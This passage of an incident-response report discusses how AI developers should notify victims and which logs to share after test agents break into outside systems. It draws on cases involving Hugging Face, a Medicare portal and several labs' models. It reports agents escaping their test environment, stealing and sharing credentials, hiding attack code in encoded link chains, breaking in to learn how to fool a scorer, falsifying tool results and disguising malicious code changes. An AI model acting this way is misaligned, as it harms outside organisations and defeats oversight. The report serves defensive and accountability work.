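| Agent identifiers | Some commercial agents | Would have failed |
| Signed web requests | A few products, among them OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Would have failed |
| Published address ranges | Some commercial agents | Might have helped, if the ranges had covered research networks |
| Staffed contact | No documented example | Might have helped once Hugging Face had a hostname or credential to send |

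Identifiers and signatures work well for commercial products. A shop can let in a signed shopping agent and complain to the developer if the agent misbehaves. But an agent's requests carry an identifier or signature only if the agent uses the tool that adds it. The agents in July went around their intended tools and sent commands from another company's server, so their requests would have arrived unsigned. Most web traffic is also unsigned, so Hugging Face could not have concluded anything from the missing signature.

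Address ranges are harder for an agent to avoid because the network adds the address. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by having Artifactory fetch things for them, so the first outside server they contacted presumably received requests from an address that OpenAI used. On 8 July they tried to fetch material from Hugging Face this way. Most of the later attack came through the launchpad, so Hugging Face would have seen Modal's addresses. It would have needed the launchpad's record of incoming connections to trace the attack back one more step. A published list of addresses would then have helped only if it included the networks used for research, which a developer may not want to reveal to attackers. The developer could instead let a contact or a CERT check addresses privately.

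The contact would have been the most useful of these measures in July, provided its staff could search research systems. OpenAI's responders had investigated a break-in on the Artifactory server on 5 July, so they would have had good reason to look again if somebody had sent them that server's hostname a week later. The contact would also have to answer strangers at weekends, because Hugging Face's intruders got in on a Saturday. Hugging Face had OpenAI as a customer, but the veterinary clinic would have no relationship with any developer and might not get past a chatbot on a support page.

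Some measures work even if the agent does nothing to identify itself. Lee recommends planting fake credentials and fake systems, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones and any use of them is a reliable warning. Hugging Face now has tools that flag credentials used from unexpected places. Both measures give the victim firm indicators early, but neither identifies the developer. Developers could do something similar by putting a unique string or fake credential in every test environment and registering it with a body that victims can ask. The benchmark strings in Hugging Face's logs partly served this purpose by accident. An agent that noticed such a marker could remove it, so developers would need several kinds. Markers also would not help with models that other people run on their own machines.

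## Notifying the parties an agent has harmed

A developer that finds its agent in somebody else's system can spare victims most of this investigation by identifying everyone the agent affected and telling each of them enough to act. In July 2026, OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in its Artifactory software one day after responders found that agents had exploited it. Hugging Face heard from OpenAI nine days after agents entered its production systems, and an Australian government agency heard about a separate break-in after 83 days.

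Security teams have a well-practised routine for reporting flaws, which helped in JFrog's case, but they have no equally settled routine for telling a stranger that an AI agent has broken into their server.

### How vulnerability disclosure works

Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's product usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). Three documents describe the practice. ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard, advises vendors on how to receive reports and publish warnings. The CERT Coordination Center's guide covers everyone involved. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, has guidelines for flaws that affect several vendors at once, such as a bug in code that many products share. The three divide up the process differently, but it goes roughly like this:

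1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report. If nobody answers, the finder tries other contacts or asks a coordinator for help.
3. The vendor validates the report by reproducing the flaw, and judges how serious it is.
4. The vendor writes and tests a fix, often with the finder's help.
5. Meanwhile both sides keep the flaw secret under an embargo, usually with an agreed end date.
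6. The vendor releases the fix and publishes a warning, normally with a CVE number (an entry in a public catalogue of flaws) and credit to the finder.
7. If the two sides disagree, or several vendors need to publish on the same day, a coordinator such as a CERT mediates.

Coordinated disclosure lets the vendor fix its product before attackers learn of the flaw, and the finder gets credit. The finder also has some leverage, because it can publish if the vendor stalls. By default, the CERT Coordination Center publishes 45 days after the first report, even if the vendor has no fix. OpenAI is more lenient. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it sets no deadline by default but reserves the right to publish where the public interest calls for it.

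OpenAI reported the first Artifactory flaw on 6 July. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes the company's response. Its security team treated the findings as zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor), built and tested a fix, and released it to all customers. JFrog patched its cloud service and told customers who run their own copies to upgrade. OpenAI helped to reproduce the problems and check the patches. By 28 July, Willison had counted eight CVEs in the release notes that credited OpenAI staff. On 27 July, three weeks after the first report, JFrog confirmed that its software was involved. By then, customers could already install the fix.

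JFrog's account simplifies the case a little. It calls OpenAI's report immediate, and the report did come a day after OpenAI's responders found the administrator-level break-in. But the responders had already seen agents using Artifactory to move through the network on 27 June. JFrog also writes that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. The system can only have been patched against the flaws the companies knew about then, because agents got back onto the internet on 8 July and used another flaw to take over the rebuilt server on 13 July.

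The embargo also protected other Artifactory users less than usual, because embargoes are based on the assumption that attackers haven't found the flaw yet. Agents had already found several flaws and shared them with one another, and they had internet access from 8 July. Neither company reports an attack on another customer's copy. Still, FIRST's guidelines treat a flaw that somebody is already exploiting as a separate case, in which the parties may have to warn users before a fix is ready.

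### Which rules work for an intrusion

JFrog needed to learn about a flaw, and it could take a few days to fix it because nobody was in its own systems. Hugging Face needed to know that someone had been in its systems, what they had taken, and whether they would return.

CVD also assumes that the finder is blameless and wants to publish. The CERT guide advises everyone to presume that a person who takes the trouble to report a flaw probably means well. A developer whose agent has broken into a company may mean well too, but publication brings it legal trouble instead of credit. In August, Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

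In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the party that knows about the flaw wants to publish it, and the deadline for publication puts pressure on the vendor. After an agent's intrusion, the developer is the party that knows, and it has a reason to wait. The victim can't threaten to publish an intrusion it doesn't know about, so a deadline has to bind the developer.

| CVD rule | After an intrusion by an agent |
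|---|---|
| Report privately first | Keep. The victim hears before the public does |
| Wait for an acknowledgement | Keep, but phone within hours if nobody replies |
| The recipient validates before acting | Replace. The victim revokes credentials first and checks the story afterwards |
| The recipient fixes the problem | Split. The victim closes its hole and the developer stops its agents |
| Both sides stay silent until there is a fix | Replace. Only the details of unpatched flaws stay secret |
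| The finder sets the timetable | Replace. The developer has a fixed deadline |
| The finder gets credit | Drop |
| A coordinator mediates | Keep, and have the coordinator help to find victims |

Validation makes sense in coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) because many reports of flaws are wrong, and a hasty patch can break a product. A developer with a transcript of the break-in has much better evidence than most people who report flaws. If the developer is mistaken, the victim will have changed some passwords unnecessarily.

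The embargo is harder to replace because an intrusion often also involves an unpatched flaw. The developer should tell the victim immediately what its agents did in the victim's systems, but it can wait for a patch before disclosing how they got out of its own. OpenAI in effect did this on 20 July, when it told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible, a week before the public knew that the agents had escaped through Artifactory.

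The victim should also be free to share what it learns, since it may have its own customers to warn. A developer that offers details only in return for silence is using the embargo to protect itself. The two sides can still agree on when each will publish. The CERT guide's advice to avoid surprises when disclosing software flaws is just as sensible here.

### The Medicare portal

In its notice to the Australian government, OpenAI reported an intrusion as if it were a flaw. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November.

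The agent was internal, without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute. When that failed, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, though the government says it accessed no personal information.

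The delay had several parts:

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to somebody reading it | About 36 hours |
| From reading to confirming the flaw | 4 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office hearing | 9 days |
| From the email to the public announcement | 14 days |

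OpenAI had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The scale of that search partly explains the first 54 days, but not the next 29.

At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia had set up for cybersecurity tips from the public. The subject was a "security vulnerability". Staff found the email in their daily sweep of the inbox at 2.12 pm the next day, a Friday. On Monday the agency's security chief told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability", and his team began checking whether it was real. They confirmed it on Tuesday with the help of penetration testers, who break into systems to find weaknesses.

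The staff followed standard practice for coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) by triaging the report, validating it and starting to fix the problem, but the more urgent news was that someone had already accessed the system. OpenAI disclosed this in its email, explaining that the model had read parts of internal files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. OpenAI also said it had found no sign of access to patient records, deleted data or continuing access, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. This was better than what many victims get, but the email arrived late, in an inbox for tips, and looked like a routine bug report. Services Australia had a security operations centre staffed around the clock, so a phone call would probably have reached an analyst that night.

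Albanese objected to the delay and the manner of the notice. According to Fortune, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI held a technical briefing on 22 September. By then, officials were also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems might be affected. The government closed the portal and moved its data, even though the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive".

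Australia bears part of the blame because its agencies failed to detect the intrusion for nearly three months, which the inquiry was also to examine. Even a party that is warned quickly may respond slowly. When Krebs on Security (2026) warned CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that somebody had leaked its passwords and keys online, CISA acknowledged the warning quickly but took more than 48 hours to cancel many of the leaked credentials. A developer should therefore send the list of exposed credentials first.

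Two earlier OpenAI statements could have falsely reassured Services Australia, if anyone there had read them. In late July, Claims Journal (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had found no other activity on the scale or severity of the Hugging Face attack. That may well have been accurate, but the Medicare break-in had happened more than five weeks earlier. The technical report of 26 August promised a new protocol for misaligned behaviour, which would include notifying affected parties "where appropriate". By then OpenAI had known about the Medicare break-in for at least two weeks, and it took two more weeks to send the email. White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to members of the Australian parliament.

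### Others caught up in the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face used accounts and machines belonging to several other parties, who learned of it in very different ways.

The launchpad was a Modal customer's application connected with CyberGym, an older security benchmark. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face named Modal in their late-July accounts, and Reuters was the first to report the company's involvement (Fortune, 2026). Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, then confirmed to reporters that the agents had used the customer's application (Axios, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). Modal may have known for some time. If Hugging Face shut the launchpad down together with the outside vendor, as noze reported, Modal probably heard first from another victim. OpenAI's account of the response gives no date on which it told Modal's customer.

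OpenAI's report gives no date for notifying the owner of the "Organization 1" account, which the agents used for storage. Agents found the account's login details in a public archive of pasted text on 9 July and were uploading files to the account within 45 minutes. After 19 July, OpenAI arranged to preserve the files and remove them from public view. It reports no harm to the service beyond the use of this account and does not name the service. The name would be useful to other customers who might want to check their own accounts. Swarm traces reports that agents uploaded vulnerable software images to Docker Hub, a public library of such images, but this may or may not be the service that OpenAI left unnamed.

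In May and July, the agents also found Hugging Face users' access tokens online. OpenAI may not have known who these users were, but Hugging Face did, because it can match a token to an account and cancel it. Still, a user who followed Hugging Face's general advice to replace tokens would not have known that an agent had used theirs. A developer that finds a stranger's token in a transcript can send it to the company that issued it and ask for the owner to be warned. If OpenAI had followed up the internet access that an internal team noticed around 26 May and reported the tokens, Hugging Face could have had its first warning about six weeks before the July attack.

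The agents also took dozens of keys to other companies' services from Hugging Face's systems on 12 July. Only Hugging Face could identify the services, so the notice to Hugging Face also had to contain enough detail for it to warn those companies.

Parse, a startup, learned on 11 September that OpenAI agents had tried to use its product in June. Three people from Parse then looked for other traces of agent activity. They found that agents had used a public link-shortening service to store attack code in pieces, with each link leading to the next. Together with other researchers, they decoded more than 80,000 of these programs. They told Hugging Face on 21 September and OpenAI on 24 September. Hugging Face recognised the code and had cancelled the exposed credentials in July, but it had not known about this list of links, which had been public for over two months.

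OpenAI presumably had records of its agents creating the links. It could have searched for the links in July, given Hugging Face the list and asked the service to take them down. Instead, one affected company had to learn from another where its stolen data was.

Other organisations found out by looking for themselves. Willison reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites after the news about the German wiki and found edits by OpenAI agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries. He also covers a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, which outside researchers made public in September.

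### Disclosures by other developers and testers

After OpenAI's announcement in July, other organisations disclosed that models had entered real systems during tests. The dates below cover these cases and, for comparison, OpenAI's. A dash marks a date missing from the accounts used here.

| Case (2026) | Agents acted | Operator found out | Affected party heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
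| Administrator flaw in Artifactory | 26 June | 5 July | 6 July | 27 July |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Parse | June | – | 11 September | 25 September |
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one party not reached | 30 July |
| Google | May | July | – | 18 September |
| Meta | – | – | – | 5 August |
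| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before publication (GitHub) | Early August |

Anthropic handled notification fairly well. It identified the incidents on a Friday, contacted the three affected organisations the following Monday, and published three days later. Its post describes each incident separately, including the worst one, in which a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. The post leaves out the victims' names, which is reasonable as long as the victims know. But one of the three had still not heard when Anthropic published. The post also doesn't mention notifying the operators of the other 14 systems that ran the model's malicious package. Anthropic may not know who they are, but PyPI has the indicators and might be able to help find them.

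Anthropic also told Irregular, the firm that ran the tests, on 27 July. Two days later Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar incident involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI described it in a post of 4 August, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*. The timing suggests that the first notice led to the second, though nobody has said so. In both companies' accounts, a made-up target in a test shared its name with a real website. If it was the same website, two developers' models had been in its owner's systems, and the owner would have needed a single account of what each had done, which only Irregular was in a position to write. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular has also been in touch about related incidents involving other developers' models.

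One of those developers was Meta. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed an incident. According to its statement in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the model exploited a flaw in another company's service, much as in the earlier cases, after Irregular had mistakenly left it with internet access. Two days later, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive with questions about the incident, and she still had to call the target undisclosed.

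A statement this short gives other companies nothing to search their logs for. It also doesn't show whether the victim got a proper notice, since a developer can send the victim a full account and give the press one sentence, or do the reverse.

Google waited longer still to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, during a test by Irregular. It knew by July but didn't confirm the break-ins until 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about them. Google's reason, as Willison summarises it, was that the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it realised that the company was real. That is a fair argument against a press release but a poor one against telling the three companies. The model had guessed passwords in one case and found working credentials in a public place in the other two. Anyone else could have done the same, and the companies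 needed to know about the weak passwords and exposed credentials to change them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, was running models it had not trained when they attacked people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and had stopped everything within about an hour.

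Before publishing, the institute told GitHub, which helped remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had dealt with. Telling GitHub first was sensible because it could reach those users through their accounts, and a message from GitHub is more believable than one from a stranger. The maintainer already knew that the code was malicious but had no way to know that it came from a government test. The institute was slower to tell OpenAI, which heard on 3 August, six days after the detection. Developers need early notice too, because the same model may be doing the same thing in someone else's test.

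Anthropic's November 2025 report on a cyber-espionage campaign describes an older kind of case, in which people misuse a model on purpose. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. It detected the activity in mid-September 2025, spent about ten days banning accounts, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities, and published the report on 13 November. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised the report for including no indicators of compromise, which left organisations that Anthropic had not contacted unable to check whether they were also victims.

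One reason to withhold indicators in a case like that is that a live attacker can read them and change its methods. That reason hardly applies to a developer's own agents after the developer has shut them down. Even in the espionage case, Anthropic could have given the indicators to CERTs privately.

### A model first notice

The deadlines for a notice should start when anyone at the developer has good reason to think an agent got into an outside system. If they started at the end of the investigation, the developer could postpone them by investigating slowly. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July, within a day of OpenAI's first useful alert, so a 24-hour deadline is demanding but possible.

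A reasonable threshold for notifying a party is that the agent logged in without permission, ran code, used or copied a credential, or read or changed anything that was not public. Scans alone don't need individual notices, since most internet-facing systems are scanned all the time. The Anthropic model that broke into one company had first scanned about 9,000 targets, and 9,000 emails about scans would bury the notice about the break-in. For scans, the developer could send a list of its addresses to the national CERT.

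Within 24 hours, the developer should tell the victim:

- that an AI agent entered its systems, and which company is responsible for the agent;
- when this happened, in UTC, and which systems and accounts the agent used;
- which credentials to cancel, identified by account name or hash;
- the addresses, file names and other indicators to search for;
- whether the agent has stopped, and how the developer knows;
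- what the developer has not yet checked;
- whom to phone, at any hour.

For the veterinary clinic whose database a travel agency's agent deleted, such a notice could be quite short:

> An AI agent running on our model deleted a database on your server today. It logged in from 203.0.113.24 at 14:02 UTC with a password it had found on a public web page, and sent the delete command at 14:06. We blocked the agent at 16:30. We have found no sign that it copied your data, but we have checked only this one run so far. Please change the password for the account "backup" now, and stop using the affected disk, because a specialist may still be able to recover the data. Please also keep your server logs, as we are keeping ours. To check that this message is real, please look up our main number and quote case 4471. Somebody will answer at any hour. You may share this message with anyone.

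It contains no explanation of the cause and no admission of fault, so the developer's lawyers should not need a week to approve it.

A message like this also looks a lot like a scam, because it comes from a stranger, reports an emergency and asks for quick action. The developer should therefore use two channels, such as an email to the security contact and a phone call through the switchboard, and let the recipient check the message independently. If the developer can't reach the victim, as happened to Anthropic, it can ask the victim's hosting provider or national CERT to pass the message on. A small organisation may trust either one more than an AI company it has never dealt with.

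Within three days, the developer should add what the victim needs to work out the damage:

- a timeline of what the agent did in the victim's systems, and what it read, copied or changed;
- every outside place where the agent put copies, such as storage accounts and shortened links, and whether the copies are still there;
- other companies' keys or customers' data that the agent came across, so that the victim can warn their owners;
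- the name of the model and of any other business that was running the agent;
- whom else the developer has told, and when it plans to publish.

The second item would have prevented Hugging Face's surprise in September. Developers that have promised their customers confidentiality may find the fourth awkward, and they should write an exception for such incidents into their contracts.

Within about a month, the developer should explain in writing why the agent caused the harm, what has changed since, and which records staff searched for other victims and other runs. OpenAI's technical report came 37 days after the first call about the shared intrusion, and it covered far more than a single victim would need. The developer should also correct its earlier notices as it learns more and say which statements were wrong. If it told a victim on the first day that the agent had copied nothing, and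 then finds a copy in the third week, the 24-hour deadline starts again.

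## Which logs and transcripts to ask for

A notice is the developer's summary of what happened. The harmed party needs some of the underlying records to check it or to act on something it leaves out.

Asking for everything would slow the victim down. After the July attack, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Three people spent six days on site with this material, and their AI agents read it using roughly $400,000 worth of model time that OpenAI supplied free. The veterinary clinic could not review that much material, and even Hugging Face would not have wanted to before deciding which passwords to change.

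### Starting from the decisions

It is easier to start from the decisions the victim has to make, and to ask for the smallest record that supports each one.

| Decision | Minimum record | How soon | Sensitive content | Redaction that keeps it useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the attack | Which runs are still going, and the addresses, accounts and credentials they use | Hours | Live credentials | Send hashes and account names instead of the secrets |
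| Measure the extent | Every successful action on the victim's systems, and the data it read, copied or changed | 1–3 days | Other victims' names and data | Replace each name with a fixed label, such as "Company B" |
| Remove footholds | Accounts, keys, connections and programs the agents left behind, and outside places where they put copies | 1–3 days | Working attack code, links to stolen data | Send file hashes and locations, and the code only on request |
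| Fix the flaw | The requests that worked, and the server's replies | 3 days | Unpatched flaws in other companies' products | Send the victim's part in full and hold back the rest until a patch is out |
| Warn customers | Customer accounts, records and keys the agents touched | 3 days or sooner | Personal data | Send account names without the contents |
| Judge recurrence | The task, the system prompt, the reasoning at the main turning points, and later changes | 2–4 weeks | Trade secrets about training | Give rough sizes for numbers and paraphrase some of the reasoning |
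| Claim costs | A signed timeline and an index of the full records | Months, but the developer must stop deleting on day one | Legal advice | Leave out the advice and list what is missing |

The time limits are rough, but the law sometimes sets a deadline. EU data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours after it learns of a personal data breach to tell its regulator, so a European victim may need the list of customer records almost as urgently as the list of credentials.

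The victim should ask for successful actions first. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a company blog's retelling of Hugging Face's timeline, notes that failed paths vastly outnumbered successful ones. The agents also rebuilt their tools in each sandbox and kept nothing persistent on disk, so a search of Hugging Face's disks would have missed much of what mattered. According to OpenAI, the agents used stolen credentials to enrol an outside machine in Hugging Face's private network and started containers (isolated programs) with deep access to the underlying computers. A list of footholds should include such connections and containers as well as files.

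The request should also ask for the logs and transcripts in readable text, or for whatever the victim needs to decode them. Intelliway points out that the encryption key Hugging Face had to recover was in the agents' own logs. A developer with the transcripts could therefore have sent it on the first day. The outside researchers who later decoded the agents' chains of links had a harder job. *Swarm traces* describes hundreds of encoding formats, some with layers of encryption whose keys appeared only in other chains.

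Each line of an activity log should give the time in UTC, an identifier for the run, the system contacted, the credential used (as a hash), the command and the result. Developers may not have all of this in one place. The transcripts that OpenAI gave METR had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those in the time available. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A victim would need the same missing times to match a transcript to its own server logs, so it should also ask for the developer's network logs.

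Redaction works best when the victim can still connect one line to another. If a developer blacks out every account name, the victim can't tell whether one account took 50 actions or 50 accounts took one each. Replacing each name with a fixed label solves this. The developer can often remove exact numbers too. In the messages that METR published, OpenAI replaced the agents' remaining budgets with phrases such as "large budget", and a reader can still see why one agent handed its work to another.

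A victim may need details that are redacted from the public version of a log or transcript. Swarm traces, for example, removed user and repository names from its dataset at Hugging Face's request, but Hugging Face needs those names in its own copy.

### Records that explain the cause

Most of these records help the victim repair its systems. To judge whether the harm will happen again, the victim has to know the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell and colleagues, is the fullest guide to the records needed to find it. The paper adapts "human factors" methods, which aviation investigators use to trace an accident from a person's mistake back to the conditions and management decisions behind it.

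| Class of cause | What it covers | Records that help | Example from July |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, harness | System prompt, harness logs, technical documentation, change logs | Training had rewarded some agents for getting around broken tasks |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent met | User's prompt, web pages and files it read, tool permissions and errors | Some test tasks appear to have been impossible |
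| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | Reasoning, actions and timestamps, which also help with the other two classes | Agents wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean visible flaws in an agent's behavior, without assuming that it thinks like a person. The three classes are also causally linked, since the system and its surroundings give rise to the errors, which are the closest of the three to the harm.

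The July case shows why a victim needs more than one class of record. OpenAI reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that the system prompt and harness of its commercial coding product cut the agents' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier rate. A victim that learned only the model's name would not know about the tasks or the prompt, both of which seem to have mattered a great deal.

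Ezell and colleagues divide the records into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. They propose that every incident report include a redacted log, the exact model version and a description of the tools. The developer would keep the complete logs, change logs and details of each tool's state, and give them to investigators on request. In serious cases, investigators might also need access to the model itself to rerun the incident.

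They test the framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers had shown that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem, and public advisories described what could happen. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the assistant had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. To find out, they would need the email as the model received it, the prompts and outputs in between, and the model's reasoning.

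The framework has two gaps for a harmed party. It is meant to explain causes, so it leaves out indicators of compromise, stolen credentials and copies of data, which the victim needs first. It also deals mainly with one system at a time. It recommends logs for every model within a system, but the agents in July were separate runs that were never supposed to interact. Much of the explanation was in the messages they left for one another on a package server, which a request for "the agent's logs" might have missed.

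No newer work has settled the matter. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a July 2026 review, discusses the framework alongside work by Mylius, who used fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to combinations of causes) and had language models suggest causes from incident reports. The review calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent" and lists the purpose of incident reports, and the information they need to serve it, as an open problem. A harmed party therefore can't ask for "the standard incident log" and has to specify what it wants.

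### What transcripts add to the victim's logs

In one case, hackers used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to break into companies, and investigators recovered full session logs from the machine that ran the agents. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 recovered sessions, with the hackers' prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' reasoning. The sessions and other files on the machine documented breaches of at least 14 companies. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*, which names the investigators as OpenAnalysis, reports that the hackers set broad goals and the agents worked out the technical steps. Each victim's own logs could have shown some of those steps, but not the hackers' goals or the other companies they breached.

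In the Hugging Face case the transcripts changed two important conclusions, about why the agents came and how many there were.

Hugging Face sensibly inferred that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, since the only customer datasets they opened, five in all, seemed to hold test material.

But METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and were worried about the scorer. Agents that had seen an answer called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find it in their transcripts and fail them. On 9 July, an agent noticed a restricted Hugging Face dataset of records from another model's attempts at a similar test and asked whether anyone had a Hugging Face login. The agents hoped such records would show them how the scorer worked.

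OpenAI and METR published on the same day but disagree about why the agents broke into production. OpenAI's technical report describes the models as trying to find or steal solutions, while METR concludes that learning how to trick the scorer seems to have mattered more. METR's reading fits the timing better, because the agents had the answers more than two days before the break-in. There were about 700 agents, though, and some may well have wanted solutions too. Whichever reading is right, a developer's summary of the agents' motives can't replace the transcripts of their reasoning.

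The motive affects what Hugging Face should have done next:

| | If the agents wanted solutions | If they wanted to understand the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look for damage | Datasets with answers | Anything that might describe the test, including chat messages and server settings |
| Whom to warn | Owners of those datasets | Anyone who hosts or writes about the test |
| What the developer should change | Keep answers away from agents | Remove impossible tasks and stop rewarding agents for cheating |

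The second column is much broader. According to METR, one coordinating agent sent others to map the routes out of Hugging Face's network, to look for a connection between Hugging Face's servers and the computers running the test. They found none. A victim thinking only of stolen answers might not have checked for this. Hiding the answers better wouldn't have stopped agents that could already work them out.

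The number of agents matters just as much for containment. About 700 agents were sharing credentials, though Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July still described only one. A victim can tell when a single agent has left, but blocking the agent that stole a password did not stop the others that had copied it from using it. Hugging Face therefore needed a list of everything posted to the board, whichever agent had used it.

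A drop in activity could also have misled Hugging Face. Many of the agents stopped at once at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR thinks something outside the agents ended these runs, but doesn't know what. Hugging Face recovered only about half as many actions from 12 July as from the day before. The remaining agents still had access until the security team cut it on 13 July, but Hugging Face could have taken the drop as a sign that the attacker was losing interest or running into better defences.

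Stopping every run would still not have been enough. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents on its own network, using a different unreleased model, found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package server's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. A victim should therefore ask where the agents left its credentials, even after the developer has confirmed that the agents have stopped.

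### When to ask for the chain of thought

An activity log is enough for most of the urgent work. The clinic can restore its database and change its password if it knows which commands the agent sent, when it sent them, and whether it copied anything. It doesn't need the model's reasoning. Activity logs are also shorter than reasoning text, and developers are more willing to share them because reasoning text can reveal how a developer trains its models.

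The chain of thought is useful when the victim wants to know why the agent acted as it did, or what it meant to do next. In the clinic's case, a few lines of reasoning would show that the agent had mistaken the clinic's database for one of the travel agency's. The agency could then fix the task description, and the clinic could worry less about a second attack.

Plans that an agent never carried out may appear only in its reasoning. In METR's paraphrase, one agent that got an error message after Hugging Face cut off access reasoned that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Hugging Face's logs would have shown only that the agent's requests stopped. The reasoning shows that it might have tried again, which is a good reason to keep the blocks in place until the developer has ended the run.

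Reasoning text can mislead. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's stated reasoning can differ from its actual reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which models wrote openly about cheating before they cheated. Strong training pressure against such thoughts could teach the models to hide the cheating. The harmed party should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on its reasoning text. METR writes that OpenAI tries to avoid this.

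A model can also be sincere in its chain of thought and still be wrong about the facts. The agents in July wrote at length about a transcript check that OpenAI wasn't running. Their reasoning is good evidence of what they were trying to get past, but not of how the test worked.

A transcript can also be persuasive. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with an innocent-looking description. The AI agent that summarised this transcript for METR didn't make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. A second AI agent, which METR had review the episode, suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR found that its AI readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

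In this case, the agents were probably more candid in their reasoning than in some of their recorded actions. Some agents falsified tool results in their transcripts, but METR saw little interest among them in altering their chain of thought, and one wondered whether anyone logged its thoughts at all. A victim should ask for the reasoning and the actions together, and trust the reasoning most where the timing of the actions supports it.

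### How long the records last

A request for logs can succeed only if the developer still has them. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation starts. They suggest longer periods for riskier work, such as agents that make financial decisions or have access to people's accounts. Their advice is mostly about products that customers use, where privacy is a reason to delete logs early. Privacy is a much weaker reason to delete logs of a developer's own tests, so the main argument for deleting those is the cost of storage.

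OpenAI's technical report gives no retention period for internal runs. On 26 August the company could still describe what an agent had reasoned and done in a training run on 8 May, 110 days earlier. But this shows only that some old records survived, and a victim can't rely on that happening in other cases.

Some records also disappear during ordinary repairs. OpenAI's rebuild of its package server wiped the early message board. The company says it had preserved the old server's storage the day before, so the messages may still exist. METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. Resets of the agents' containers removed recent parts of some transcripts. A request to preserve evidence should therefore mention server storage and backups as well as transcripts.

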